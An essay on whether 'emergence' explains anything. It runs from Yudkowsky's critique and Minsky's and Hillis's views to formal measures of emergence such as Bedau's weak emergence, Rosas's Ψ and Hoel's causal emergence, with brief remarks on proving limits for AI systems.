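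He next asked what new predictions people can make about minds once they hear that intelligence is emergent. In his view they can make none, because the statement does not describe any mechanism from which they could work out what a mind will do. They may still feel that intelligence has been explained, and so stop looking for an explanation.

Yudkowsky finished with two exercises. The first is to delete the word "emergent". Calling an ant colony's behaviour "the outcome" of many ants interacting, instead of "the emergent outcome", seems to lose nothing. The second is to replace "emergent" with "magical" and check whether the new sentence fits exactly the same observations. He thought it usually would.

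Yudkowsky also suggested saying instead that people can predict some of an ant colony's behaviour using models of individual ants, without any variable for the colony as a whole. This is better than the original sentence because it could turn out to be false. A model in which each ant follows scent trails would support the claim if it predicted how fast a colony abandons an empty food source. If the model worked only after someone added a variable for the colony's hunger, the claim would be false for that behaviour. One reader replied that this is what careful people mean by "emergent" anyway. If so, the word does have a meaning, at least as careful people use it, and Yudkowsky's sentence states it.

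His arguments are not equally good. A description can apply to nearly everything and still be worth stating. "Made of atoms" applies to every solid object, yet some serious scientists doubted it until the early twentieth century. The deletion exercise likewise depends on what the audience already believes. A neuroscientist learns nothing from "Intelligence emerges from neurons", but the sentence contradicts the belief that thinking takes place in an immaterial soul. The argument about prediction is harder to answer, and commenters mostly debated whether anyone could.

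### The demand for a counterexample

A commenter called HI asked whether superconductivity and ferromagnetism were perfect examples of emergence. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance when cold enough. In a ferromagnet, such as iron, the magnetic fields of vast numbers of atoms line up. Yudkowsky agreed that both were emergent, but said the problem was that "non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism" were too.

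Another commenter, Perplexed, later objected that a lump of non-superconducting material consists of smaller pieces that do not superconduct either, so nothing new appears in the whole. This is a good answer to what Yudkowsky literally wrote, but Yudkowsky could have put his point better. An ordinary copper wire has electrical resistance because electrons scatter off vibrating atoms and impurities. No single atom has resistance in this sense. The copper's resistance is therefore just as emergent as the superconductor's lack of it, so knowing that a material's electrical behaviour is emergent does not help predict whether it will resist current or superconduct.

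Yudkowsky had argued in earlier essays that an idea is strong because of what it rules out, and when readers kept offering examples of emergence, he lost patience and wrote, "Tell me what it isn't!" He also asked whether emergence belongs to the thing itself or to someone's view of it and, if it belongs to the view, whether it expresses knowledge or ignorance. A useful concept should let people infer something beyond its definition. A commenter in the same exchange pointed out that the set of left-handed, red-haired Canadian women is easy to define, but that knowing someone belongs to it probably tells you nothing more.

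A commenter called Jadagul gave one of the best answers, using traffic jams as an example. If a ten-car pile-up has closed five of six lanes, the pile-up explains the jam. But a jam can also form on a crowded road where many drivers brake in response to one another and no single cause dominates. On this view, only the second kind of jam is emergent.

This definition excludes some cases, and it has practical consequences. Towing away the wrecked cars will clear the first jam, but removing any one car from the second will make little difference. The authorities would have to reduce the number of cars or get drivers to leave more space. So we can use the label to make a rough prediction about what kind of remedy will work, but not about how much extra space drivers need.

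Other readers used "emergent" for order that nobody directs. Prices in a free market result from many separate transactions, while in a planned economy an office sets them. A bee colony's activity is the combined work of many bees, though people once thought the queen controlled it. One reader valued the idea as a defence against conspiracy theories. A society can be orderly without a commander, because people may enforce its rules by shunning anyone who breaks them.

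This definition also rules out a particular kind of cause. It would be pointless, for example, to look for whoever sets the price of tomatoes in a street market. But the definition classifies whole systems and explains little about what happens inside them. Nothing directs the cells in Life, so every pattern on the board counts as emergent, from a glider to a random mess.

Video-game players call play emergent when it results from the rules without the designers having scripted it. In the online game Asheron's Call, for example, players were supposed to kill monsters and gain levels, but some let rabbits kill them repeatedly so that the rabbits gained levels. This definition is close to one of Chalmers's, and it helps engineers identify behaviour that a designer did not plan for. By Yudkowsky's test, though, it mainly describes what the designers failed to foresee.

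### Simple models of complicated things

A more promising suggestion was that a phenomenon is emergent when a simple large-scale model describes it well without the small-scale details. Water consists of molecules, but engineers can predict how it will flow through a pipe by treating it as a continuous fluid. The commenter who made this suggestion considered people extremely lucky that such models exist.

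Calling water's flow emergent in this sense is informative because it makes a testable claim that a model with far fewer variables will predict the flow accurately. The definition also distinguishes between two patterns in the Game of Life. One sentence can describe a lone glider's motion, but nobody has a comparably short description of the growth of the R-pentomino, Bedau's example.

Another commenter tried to turn this into mathematics using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. He took a system M that consists of n small identical parts, each called C, and is fully determined by them. The system is emergent if some approximation of it, M′, satisfies

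```
K(M′) << n × K(C)
```

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity and << means "is much smaller than". In other words, a good description of the whole must be much shorter than n separate descriptions of the part.

Simple repetition passes this test. A large triangle tiled with small identical ones, 1,000 along each side, contains a million of them. If it takes 100 bits to describe one small triangle, the right-hand side of the formula is 100 million bits. But a program that describes one small triangle and how to tile the rest might take only a few hundred bits. The tiled triangle therefore counts as emergent, even though its parts do not interact.

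Another reader had offered this figure, a triangle tiled with triangles, as an obvious case of something that is not emergent. Yudkowsky had joked that an advocate of emergence would call it emergent anyway. He was right about this definition, at least, because its formula counts the figure as emergent. The person who proposed the definition said that the particulars were not important, but they determine whether it excludes anything interesting. A better version would have to account for interaction and specify how accurate the approximation must be.

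### Minsky's box

Two AI researchers had dealt with much of this in the 1980s. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, described the mind as a society of simple parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In one section, *Holes and Parts*, he parodied people who think that life and mind must be more than an arrangement of parts.

His character the Holist sets out to prove that no box can hold a mouse. A box is six boards nailed together. No single board has any "mousetightness", because a mouse can walk away from it. If one board has none, the Holist reasons, then six boards have none either, so the box cannot hold the mouse.

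A board blocks movement in one direction. Six boards, properly arranged, block every direction, and that is all containment is. The Holist's mistake is to look for a small amount of containment in each board. Minsky explains containment without the word "emergence", and adding it would contribute nothing. But the Holist's mistake shows why people might want such a word, as a reminder that a whole can have a property that none of its parts has even slightly.

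A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined telling a philosopher that he planned to use NAND gates, which are simple electronic switches, to build a machine that understands Chinese. The philosopher objects that no gate understands Chinese even a little, so no collection of gates can. The builder answers that understanding will be an emergent property of the whole system, and then offers to explain the code. Calling understanding emergent is enough to show that the philosopher's conclusion does not follow, but the builder needs the code to show that the machine will work.

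Minsky's box is also a simple case of a system that is unpredictable in detail but provably constrained. Nobody knows where in the box the mouse will be in an hour. But if the mouse starts inside, every way out leads through a board, and the mouse cannot get through any board, then it will still be inside. "The mouse is inside" is an invariant. The proof doesn't depend on how the mouse thinks, but it does assume that the mouse can't gnaw through the boards, which would have to be checked.

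Another reader gave an example from Go, which Hofstadter had used in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. Under most rules, players may not place a stone where it would have no empty point beside it, unless the move captures something. If a group surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, the opponent has to fill both to capture it. But a stone placed in either eye would have no empty point beside it, and it would capture nothing because the other eye is still open. The opponent therefore cannot legally fill either eye, and the group is safe as long as its owner does not fill one. This is not written in the rules, but players can prove it from them in a few lines.

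### Hillis's emergent machine

Danny Hillis, who designed computers with tens of thousands of processors, had a stronger practical interest in emergence than most of its critics. *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988) begins with snowflakes, whose elaborate shapes follow from simple forces between water molecules. Hillis wrote that it would be very convenient if intelligence appeared in the same way once someone had connected enough artificial neurons, because people could then build a thinking machine without understanding thought.

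Hillis found the idea of emergence seductive but unhelpful, because it does not tell anyone how to build a thinking machine or explain why such a machine would think. He also thought the idea was popular partly because it is obscure. It lets people believe that the brain obeys physical causes while denying that anyone could explain thought in terms of the brain's parts. He wrote that this ignorance gives people who dislike mechanical explanations of the mind "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

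Hillis made this complaint 19 years before Yudkowsky made a very similar one, but he did not give up on emergence. He suggested that a large system of interacting parts might support symbolic thought, the kind that uses words and explicit rules. He illustrated this with a story, offered as a parable rather than a theory, about apes that imitated one another's sounds. The catchiest "songs" spread, some came to fit particular situations, and apes that paid attention to them learned useful things, such as where there was food. Over time the songs became language and knowledge, while the apes evolved bigger brains to hold them.

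Hillis then asked what a builder would need to know, starting with how much information the machine must store. Experiments on memorising syllables suggested that people commit less than 100 bits per second to long-term memory. Someone who learned at that rate for 16 hours a day and forgot nothing would have about 42 billion bits after 20 years. Real rates seemed much lower, so he estimated that a machine would need a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100. That is 125 megabytes, a figure that pleased him as an engineer but rather upset him as a human being.

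The estimate is definite enough for experiments to correct, unlike the claim that "intelligence is emergent". But knowing the size of a memory leaves open the hardest part, which is what to put in it and how the parts should interact. Hillis treated memory size as one requirement among others, including how quickly the machine must be able to read its memory.

### What the essay left unanswered

Several readers replied to Yudkowsky that they had never thought of "emergent" as an explanation. They used it to mark a class of explanations, in which the behaviour of the whole comes from the interactions of its parts. An economist who learns that a crash is emergent, for example, knows to study how investors react to one another before looking for a special cause. Their defence of the word is fair, but they also concede his main point, because the economist still has to find the explanation.

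*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* (2017) makes the stronger claim that calling consciousness emergent conveys more than calling it a phenomenon, because an emergent property is one that the smaller parts lack. This definition excludes size and mass, which particles also have. But it doesn't exclude much, as Chalmers had shown in 1990 with his examples of file cabinets and decks of cards.

Yudkowsky's essay does not quote any proponent of emergence, so it is also fair to ask whom he was arguing against. In 2025, *Emergence Spirals* criticised his argument and proposed more quantifiable measures of emergence. One commenter on LessWrong, where *Emergence Spirals* is titled *Is Emergence Magic?*, argued that Yudkowsky had treated vitalism more fairly, because he had quoted Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist who defended it. With emergence, the commenter said, he attacked the shaky versions that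 confused people put forward and ignored the best philosophers.

A defender answered in the same discussion by collecting examples of writers who praise "the power of emergence" as if it were a force. *Is Emergence Magic?* records that some people call a termite mound emergent but not a computer. Both have properties that their parts lack, so these people must mean something else by the word, and the defender thought they were worshipping a mystery. A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] The Futility of Emergence*, a 2011 discussion of the essay, mentioned a neuroeconomics textbook whose introduction says in passing that some psychological phenomena may be impossible to reduce to lower-level science because they are "emergent". This is the kind of claim Yudkowsky had in mind.

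Yudkowsky's target was real, but he did not address better versions of the idea. By 2007, Bedau's definition of weak emergence had been in print for ten years. It passes most of Yudkowsky's tests. It excludes the lone glider, and it predicts that nobody will ever find a shortcut for working out the R-pentomino's fate. "Magical" would not be an adequate substitute for "emergent" in this sense. The definition does not explain why the R-pentomino settles down after 1,103 generations rather than 900, but Bedau never claimed that it did.

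### A different meaning every time

Yudkowsky had a good reply to people who defended the word during the original debate. He asked whether they found it suspicious that so many of them thought emergence was useful yet defined it differently. In 2009, after the programmer Eric Raymond criticised his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that many people had told him the word has a useful meaning, "and it's a different meaning every time".

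Raymond called intelligence emergent if no possible account of it can use only neurons, or groups of neurons, as its units of explanation. Some readers took the proper meaning of the word from Yudkowsky's sentence about ants, in which a colony's behaviour is emergent because a model of individual ants is enough to predict it. Raymond's definition rules out an explanation from the parts alone, while the other requires one.

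Two other definitions conflict just as directly. If a phenomenon is emergent when it has a simple large-scale model, then the lone glider's motion is emergent and the R-pentomino's growth is not. Under Bedau's definition, the reverse is true. Someone told only that a machine's behaviour is "emergent" therefore cannot know whether it is unusually easy or unusually hard to predict.

A later commenter described a system that shows both kinds. In Langton's ant, a simulated ant moves over a grid of black and white squares, turning right on white and left on black and changing the colour of each square it visits. Its path is regular for a few hundred steps and then looks random. After about 10,000 steps, it starts repeating a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away along a diagonal. As far as anyone knows, the ant always ends up on such a path. The path is easy to describe once it has begun, but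 people discovered it by running the program. The commenter called it emergent because he knew the rules but had no simple model of how they lead to it, and he agreed that calling it emergent explains nothing.

Readers objected that people also disagree about the meanings of "cause", "bias" and "intelligence", and nobody wants to abolish those words. When someone raised this about "intelligence" in 2009, Yudkowsky answered that he tried to say "optimization" as often as he could. He similarly proposed that people say what they mean by "emergence" each time, just as two theologians might argue more productively if neither could use the word "God". Several definitions of "emergence" clearly have content, even though people disagree about which to use. But the disagreement is a good reason to insist on a definition before relying on the word in an argument about safety.

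### From a bad explanation to a bad design

Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that a poor explanation is more dangerous as a plan for building a machine than it is in conversation. He recalled a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance is a fact about the person who is ignorant, so it cannot be what makes the network work. He added that even if someone managed to build an AI without understanding how it works, they would have no basis for predicting that it would do anything good.

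He listed five common plans for building AI:

- Buy a computer that matches the brain's processing speed, and run the best available neural networks on it.
- Wait for the internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
- Enter a huge number of common-sense facts, and let intelligence emerge from those.
- Scan a human brain and copy it part by part.
- Evolve an AI by simulating natural selection.

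Each plan lets people believe they can build an AI without understanding intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that copying the brain and simulating evolution would both work eventually, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. But he objected that people who make such plans cannot explain in any detail why they should succeed, and so have no right to promise that they will.

He thought this explained why supporters of neural networks criticised the older, logic-based approach for not being parallel or emergent enough, but never asked how a long series of logical deductions was supposed to produce intelligence. They did not ask because they could not have answered the same question about their own networks. He compared both groups to alchemists, who memorised what various acids do and regretted how hard it was to make gold, when they needed to discover chemistry.

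A commenter, Jed_Harris, thought the criticism was fair but out of date. He wrote that the research community had mostly grown out of these ideas and that the projects to enter common-sense facts had always been a sideshow. The objection in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, has held up better. A reader there pointed out that people can build things they don't understand, because machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform the alternatives even though nobody understands them.

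The man who admired neural networks turned out to be right that this can produce capable AI. Today's strongest AI systems are neural networks, and the people who train them cannot explain in detail how they do most of what they do. But the success of these systems does not answer the other half of Yudkowsky's argument. An algorithm "works" in the reader's sense if it scores well on the tasks people test it on, and good scores do not establish what it will do elsewhere.

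But he overstated his case when he said that a builder who doesn't understand an AI could not predict "any kind of positive outcome" from it. Minsky's box holds a mouse whose mind nobody understands. The builder only has to understand the box and what the mouse might do to it. That kind of understanding may be enough to guarantee some limits on an AI, such as which files it can open. It is not enough to guarantee that the AI will have good goals, because that requires proving something about the part nobody understands.

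The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the kind of understanding Yudkowsky wanted would be available. He replied under the essay that some systems "can just be a mass of details", and that people who want to master such a system have to master the details. He added that anyone counting on great insights should ask how many they need and how often such insights arrive, and that the record of AI research was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights into intelligence exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time.

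## Definitions precise enough to measure

Yudkowsky wanted a definition of emergence that excludes some phenomena, and researchers have proposed several that do. Some give a yes-or-no answer, and others give a number. They often give different results for the same system because they measure different things, such as how hard a behaviour is to derive, how well it predicts the future, or how many parts someone has to look at before it appears.

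### Derivation and surprise

Bedau's definition of weak emergence applies to a large-scale fact about a system's later behavior, given the system's local rule and starting state. The fact is weakly emergent if people can derive it only by simulation.

It is much easier to show that a program's result can be found without running it than to show that it can't. The first takes only one shortcut. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time, takes a million steps, but the sum can be calculated directly as half of 1,000,000 × 1,000,001, or 500,000,500,000. Showing that a program has to be run requires a proof that no shortcut exists, and Bedau did not have such a proof even for the R-pentomino.

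Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Design, Observation, Surprise!*, made the observer part of the definition. Their test has three conditions:

- A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language.
- An observer who knows the design describes the running system's global behaviour in a different language.
- The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

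In the Game of Life, the first language describes cells and neighbour counts, and the second describes gliders and their directions. The test excludes behaviour that the designer wrote down directly. It also excludes the surprise of people who don't know how a system works, such as the audience at a magic show. But like Chalmers's definitions, it depends on what the observer already knows.

Engineers can use the definition's distinction between two languages. They program a fleet of drones in terms of motors and sensor readings, but state the constraint that no two drones collide in terms of the whole fleet. A proof has to connect the two descriptions, and the part of the definition about surprise does not help with that.

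### Patterns in two things together

*Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002) defines emergence in terms of patterns rather than surprise. A pattern in a thing is a process that is simpler than the thing and produces it, at least approximately. For example, "write 01 five hundred times" is a pattern in a string of a thousand alternating digits. The emergence that X and Y generate is the amount of pattern in the two together, beyond the pattern in each separately.

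Suppose X is a string of a thousand random bits and Y is the same string with every bit flipped. Neither string has a description much shorter than itself, but the pair does, because someone can write out X and add "now flip every bit", which saves nearly a thousand bits. Two unrelated random strings generate no emergence, so the definition excludes some cases. However, two identical copies of X save just as much as X and its opposite, and few people would say that copying a string produces emergence.

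The amount also depends on how one measures simplicity and how close an approximation has to be. Goertzel wrote in 2002 that formalising the definition required arbitrary decisions and that nobody had yet used the formal version in a calculation or a proof. In *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, Goertzel (2020) admitted that his theory of pattern had relied on a measure of simplicity about which he had said little. If simplicity means the length of the shortest program, it depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes the length by at most a constant, which can matter a great deal for small objects. Goertzel proposed using several measures together instead of looking for the correct one.

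Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, used related mathematics to look for several levels of structure in one set of data. A string can be described in two stages, first by describing a class of strings that contains it and then by specifying which member of the class it is. Each extra bit used to describe the class normally shortens the second stage by about one bit. But when a few extra bits capture a real regularity, the length of the second stage drops by many bits. Bédard and Bergeron treat more than one such drop as the hallmark of emergence. This excludes random strings, which have no regularities.

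### Scope and resolution

Ryan (2006) defined emergence in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* by comparing two descriptions of a system. The scope of a description is the set of components and moments it covers, and its resolution is the smallest difference it captures. A property is emergent if it is present in the description with broader scope or coarser resolution and absent from the other.

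Ryan argued that a change of resolution alone never creates a new property, because anyone with the fine description can blur it and find the property there. If the property seems new, the observer has failed to find it, and Ryan put behaviour that only simulation reveals in this category too. Widening the scope from a part to the whole, however, can create a new property. A Möbius strip, a loop of paper with a half twist, has only one side. If the strip is modelled as a ring of triangles, removing any one triangle leaves a piece with two sides, so no amount of detail about a piece of the loop will show that the whole loop is one-sided.

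Ordinary sums and averages do not count as emergent in this sense. A pile of bricks has the same total weight in any arrangement, so the weight carries no information about how the bricks are organised.

Another of Ryan's examples comes from cryptography and is more useful to an engineer. Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 10, say 7. The designer picks a second number from the same range at random, say 3, computes 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, and keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 11. Three people each receive one of the remainders, which are 10, 2 and 5. Any two of them can recover the secret. For example, the first two subtract their numbers to get 2 − 10 = −8, which has the same remainder as 3 when divided by 11. They then subtract 3 from 10 to get 7.

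One person alone provably learns nothing about the secret. The first share, 10, is consistent with a secret of 0 and a step of 10, a secret of 1 and a step of 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets goes with exactly one step, and the designer chose the step at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. The secret is a property of two shares together and of neither alone, so an inspector who tested shares only in isolation would never discover that they contain a secret.

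Ryan also argued that nobody can predict with certainty an emergent property that has never existed, because several theories would fit the known cases and only an experiment could decide between them. This is a fair warning about new materials or organisms, whose rules people know only from experience, but it is much less convincing for systems whose rules people write themselves. For example, people can prove that the sharing scheme will work with a prime number that nobody has ever used.

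He acknowledged that his definition is difficult to apply in practice. Someone has to decide what counts as a component, and a different choice might reveal the property within a narrower scope. Nobody can check every choice. But the definition also helps correct the common mistake of attributing a property to one object when it belongs to a combination. For example, a key opens only a door with a matching lock, so the property of opening the door belongs to the key and lock together.

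### Predicting more efficiently

The remaining definitions use information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has three. The general formula for the uncertainty of Y, called its entropy, adds up a term for each outcome's probability p:

```
H(Y) = −Σ p log2 p
```

The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y:

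```
I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)
```

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone learns X.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, used these quantities to compare a detailed description with a coarse-graining, a simpler description that groups many detailed states together. They calculated the efficiency of prediction at each level:

```
e = E / C
```

The efficiency of a description is E/C, where E is the mutual information between the system's past and its future, and C is the amount of information someone has to keep to predict as well as possible. Prokopenko, Boschetti and Ryan, in *An Information-Theoretic Primer*, informally describe this ratio as how much one can predict divided by how difficult it is to predict. The coarse description emerges from the detailed one if it has a higher efficiency.

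The standard example is a cubic centimetre of argon gas. Specifying the exact state of all its atoms takes about 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and only half of that information helps to predict their state a nanosecond later, so the efficiency is 0.5. The total energy of the gas fluctuates slightly, and specifying it takes 33.3 bits. Of those, 28.9 help to predict the energy a millisecond later, so the efficiency is 0.87. For a prediction a nanosecond ahead, the efficiency would be almost 1.

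Many coarse-grainings fail this test. The physicist James Crutchfield suggested the name "submergence" for cases where the coarse-grained description predicts less efficiently than the detailed one. The observer still chooses what to measure, but as Shalizi and Moore pointed out, the system's dynamics then determine which variables best predict those measurements.

This can help an engineer choose the variables for a specification. Boiler operators, for example, track temperature and pressure and ignore the positions of individual molecules. But the efficiency is an average over what usually happens, while a safety limit is meant for the rare times when the pressure climbs. A variable can also take dangerous values even when it is highly predictable.

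### Information that only the whole carries

Suppose two fair coin tosses are each recorded as 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only one toss still has an even chance of guessing the result, so either toss alone gives 0 bits of information about it, while both together give 1 bit. Information that is available only from the tosses together is called synergy.

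Two sources can also carry the same information about a result, or one source can carry something that the other lacks. A method called partial information decomposition divides the total into four parts:

```
I(X1,X2;Y) = redundant + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergistic
```

The one bit is entirely synergistic for the exclusive-or, and entirely redundant if X1, X2 and Y are copies of a single coin toss. Many cases are mixed. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Each input alone gives 0.31 bits about the output and the two together give 0.81, so at least 0.19 bits must be synergistic.

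Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, applied this idea to systems that change over time. They call a feature of the whole emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that none of the parts predicts separately. Calculating synergy exactly is difficult in a large system, so they also provided a simpler test:

```
Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part j now; V later)
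```

V is the feature, and the sum runs over all the parts. The feature is emergent if Ψ is above zero; otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

Their simplest example is a row of random bits whose parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd) tends to persist. Suppose that at each step the system jumps to a random row, which has the same parity as before with probability 0.9. No single bit predicts any later bit or the later parity, but the current parity gives 0.53 bits of information about the next parity, so Ψ is 0.53.

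Rosas and colleagues distinguished two kinds of emergence with two further measures:

```
Δ = max over j of [ I(V now; part j later) − Σ I(part i now; part j later) ]
Γ = max over j of I(V now; part j later)
```

If Δ is above zero, the whole influences a particular part in a way that no single part does. This is called downward causation, and it would happen if the parity of the row determined its first bit at the next step. If Ψ is above zero and Γ is zero, as in the example of persistent parity, the feature predicts its own future but not that of any single part. This is called causal decoupling. Neither term implies strong emergence, in which the parts together could not explain the whole. The parity always follows from the bits, and the theory concerns only what each part predicts alone.

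They tested the measure on Life boards of 15 by 15 cells. Each board began with two small patterns, such as gliders, facing each other, and ran for 1,000 generations. The feature V recorded which types of pattern were present, regardless of position. Ψ was 0.58 and Γ was only 0.009, so the patterns count as emergent and may be nearly decoupled from individual cells. These results don't measure how hard the collisions are to derive, which Bedau's definition depends on.

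### Counting shared information twice

Subtracting each part's information separately undercounts synergy when the parts share information. Suppose one part holds the bits a and c, another holds b and c, and the feature to predict consists of c and the exclusive-or of a and b. Together the parts give 2 bits about the feature. Each alone gives 1 bit, because each contains c. The difference is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 because the calculation subtracts c twice, even though the exclusive-or is one bit of synergy.

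Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, corrected this by adding the shared information back in stages. For n parts, the first correction adds n − 1 times the information they all share. In the example above, this adds one bit and gives the right answer.

They tried it on a simulated flock of ten birds, using the flock's centre of mass as the feature. Each bird steers towards the centre of the flock, aligns with its neighbours and avoids the nearest one. The birds circle rigidly when there is no avoidance, and the flock breaks up when there is a lot of it. They also analysed videos of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a tank.

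| System | Original Ψ | Ψ after first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flock, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Flock, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Flock, high avoidance | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
| Schools of ayu | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction turned two inconclusive results into positive ones. When Sas and colleagues applied every stage of it, the rigid flock scored highest and emergence fell steadily as avoidance increased. This contradicted the earlier finding that emergence peaks at intermediate avoidance, where the flock is lively, which had matched many people's intuitions. The researchers advised testing more settings before drawing a firm conclusion.

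It is less clear that the new numbers are right. Shared information can be defined in several ways, and Sas and colleagues used the smallest amount that any one part provides. They had expected a positive result for the fish because the schooling is visible. That is a reasonable way to check a new measure, but it means the measure has so far mostly confirmed what people could already see.

### Hoel's causal emergence

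Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, asked how much control a description of a system gives over what happens next. The measure, called effective information, is the mutual information between the state someone puts the system into and the state that follows, when each state is set equally often.

Take a system with four states. From A, B or C, it moves at random to one of A, B and C, each with probability 1/3. From D, it always stays at D. Over all four settings, every state turns up equally often as a result, so the uncertainty about the result is 2 bits. Knowing that the setting was A, B or C still leaves log2 3, or 1.58 bits, and knowing that it was D leaves none:

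```
EI (detailed) = 2 − (3/4 × 1.58 + 1/4 × 0) = 0.81 bits
```

Now group A, B and C into a single state M. M always leads to M and D always leads to D. With each of these two states set half the time, the uncertainty about the result is 1 bit, and knowing the setting removes all of it:

```
EI (grouped) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit
```

The grouped description has more effective information than the detailed one, and Hoel calls this gain causal emergence. Causal emergence can also occur without randomness, if many states lead to the same successor. In one of his examples, grouping raises the effective information of a network of six AND gates from 2.43 bits to 3 bits. Grouping can't increase effective information when every state has a different successor, because the detailed description already has the maximum.

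The gain can be very large. If 999 states shuffle among themselves and one stays put, the detailed description has about 0.011 bits and the grouped one still has 1 bit. The gain arises because the detailed experiment sets the lone state once in a thousand trials, while the grouped experiment sets it half the time.

Rosas and colleagues pointed out that grouping states can never increase mutual information if the probabilities stay the same. The four-state system shows this. Setting each detailed state equally often puts the system in group M three-quarters of the time. Keeping those weights after grouping leaves the effective information at 0.81 bits, so the extra 0.19 bits came entirely from changing the weights to one half each.

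Hoel reasonably replies that people test whether a switch controls a light by trying it on and off about equally, without weighting the trials by the number of atomic arrangements that count as "on". He also compares a grouped description to a code for a noisy telephone line, where a sender gets more information through by choosing signals that are hard to confuse. So the gain is real for someone who can choose which group to set, but it does not mean that the grouped description contains facts about the system that the detailed one lacks.

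The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) points out that the result also depends on how the states are grouped. Hoel addressed this by searching for the grouping with the most effective information. But ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways and twenty in about 52 trillion, so a complete search soon becomes impractical.

### The revised measure

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) responded to criticism of the equal weights and to criticism that his first theory picked out a single best level. The new measure divides the information by log2 n, the maximum for a description with n states. The four-state system scores 0.81 / 2 = 0.41 before grouping and 1 / 1 = 1 after grouping, a gain of 0.59.

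He reported that gains can now appear even when the weights stay the same, and one appears here. If M keeps its weight of three-quarters, the grouped system scores 0.81 / 1 = 0.81, which is still twice the detailed score. The amount of information is the same in both cases, and only the divisor has changed. The revised measure is useful because it shows how reliably a description's states control one another, relative to how many states it has. But it also gives a description a higher score for making fewer distinctions.

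In the 2025 theory, Hoel also groups states step by step and records the gain at each step. In the four-state system, merging A and B raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, and adding C raises it to 1. Hoel measures how evenly the gains are spread by taking the entropy of their shares of the total, and calls the result emergent complexity. Here the shares are 29 and 71 percent, which gives 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. A system whose gains all come from one step has an emergent complexity of zero. He published a version of the theory in *Patterns* as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026).

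The 2025 paper acknowledges that this analysis assumes one chosen path. Merging B and C first would give the same result here because the three states behave identically, but in a less symmetrical system another path could distribute the gains differently.

### Which probabilities to use

Hoel objects to the probabilities that Rosas and colleagues use, and they object to his. Rosas and colleagues usually take theirs from a system's observed behavior. They could therefore calculate Ψ from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain, even though nobody knows the brain's local rules, and they found that a prediction of the animal's wrist position was emergent from the signals. Hoel's method requires the probability of every transition, including those from states the system may never visit.

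Hoel replies that observed behaviour is a poor guide to causes. Suppose each device in a ring copies its neighbour. If every device starts at 0, nothing varies and the mutual information is zero, although each device completely controls the next. This matters for safety because an engineer wants to know what would happen in states that have not yet occurred. But setting the system to each state equally often is also arbitrary, because it gives harmless and disastrous states the same weight.

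A proof that a system stays within a limit in every run avoids this dispute because it needs no weights. In the four-state system, "the state is A, B or C" is an invariant for any run that starts in one of those states, and it is easy to check from the transitions. The same grouping that produced Hoel's gain makes the invariant easy to state. Before comparing groupings, Hoel discards those that misrepresent how the detailed system behaves. He correctly says that passing this check is not the same as causal emergence. For engineers, the check may be more useful than the score, because if a grouped model faithfully follows the detailed one, they can prove a limit on the small model and apply it to the large one.

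A high Ψ score cannot replace the proof. In the persistent parity example, Ψ would be 0.53 bits whether the parity stayed the same nine times in ten or changed nine times in ten, and an engineer who needs the parity to stay even would have to know which. Ryan's scope is more helpful here because it shows that the constraint must refer to every bit in the row and that tests of individual bits will miss any violation.

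Rare failures barely affect the scores either. Suppose A, B and C each have a one-in-a-million chance per step of leading to D. The effective information of the grouped system is still almost exactly 1 bit, but the invariant no longer holds. After a million steps, a system that started in A has a 63 percent chance of being stuck in D.

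## What cannot be predicted or proved in general

Nobody has proved that the R-pentomino has no shortcut, but mathematicians have proved impossibility results about whole classes of systems. A yes-or-no question about a class of cases is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for all of them. Many questions about computer programs are undecidable, as are many about cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change by the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. These theorems do not rule out all guarantees about systems with emergent behaviour.

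### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. Suppose such an algorithm, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicted, so H is wrong about D.

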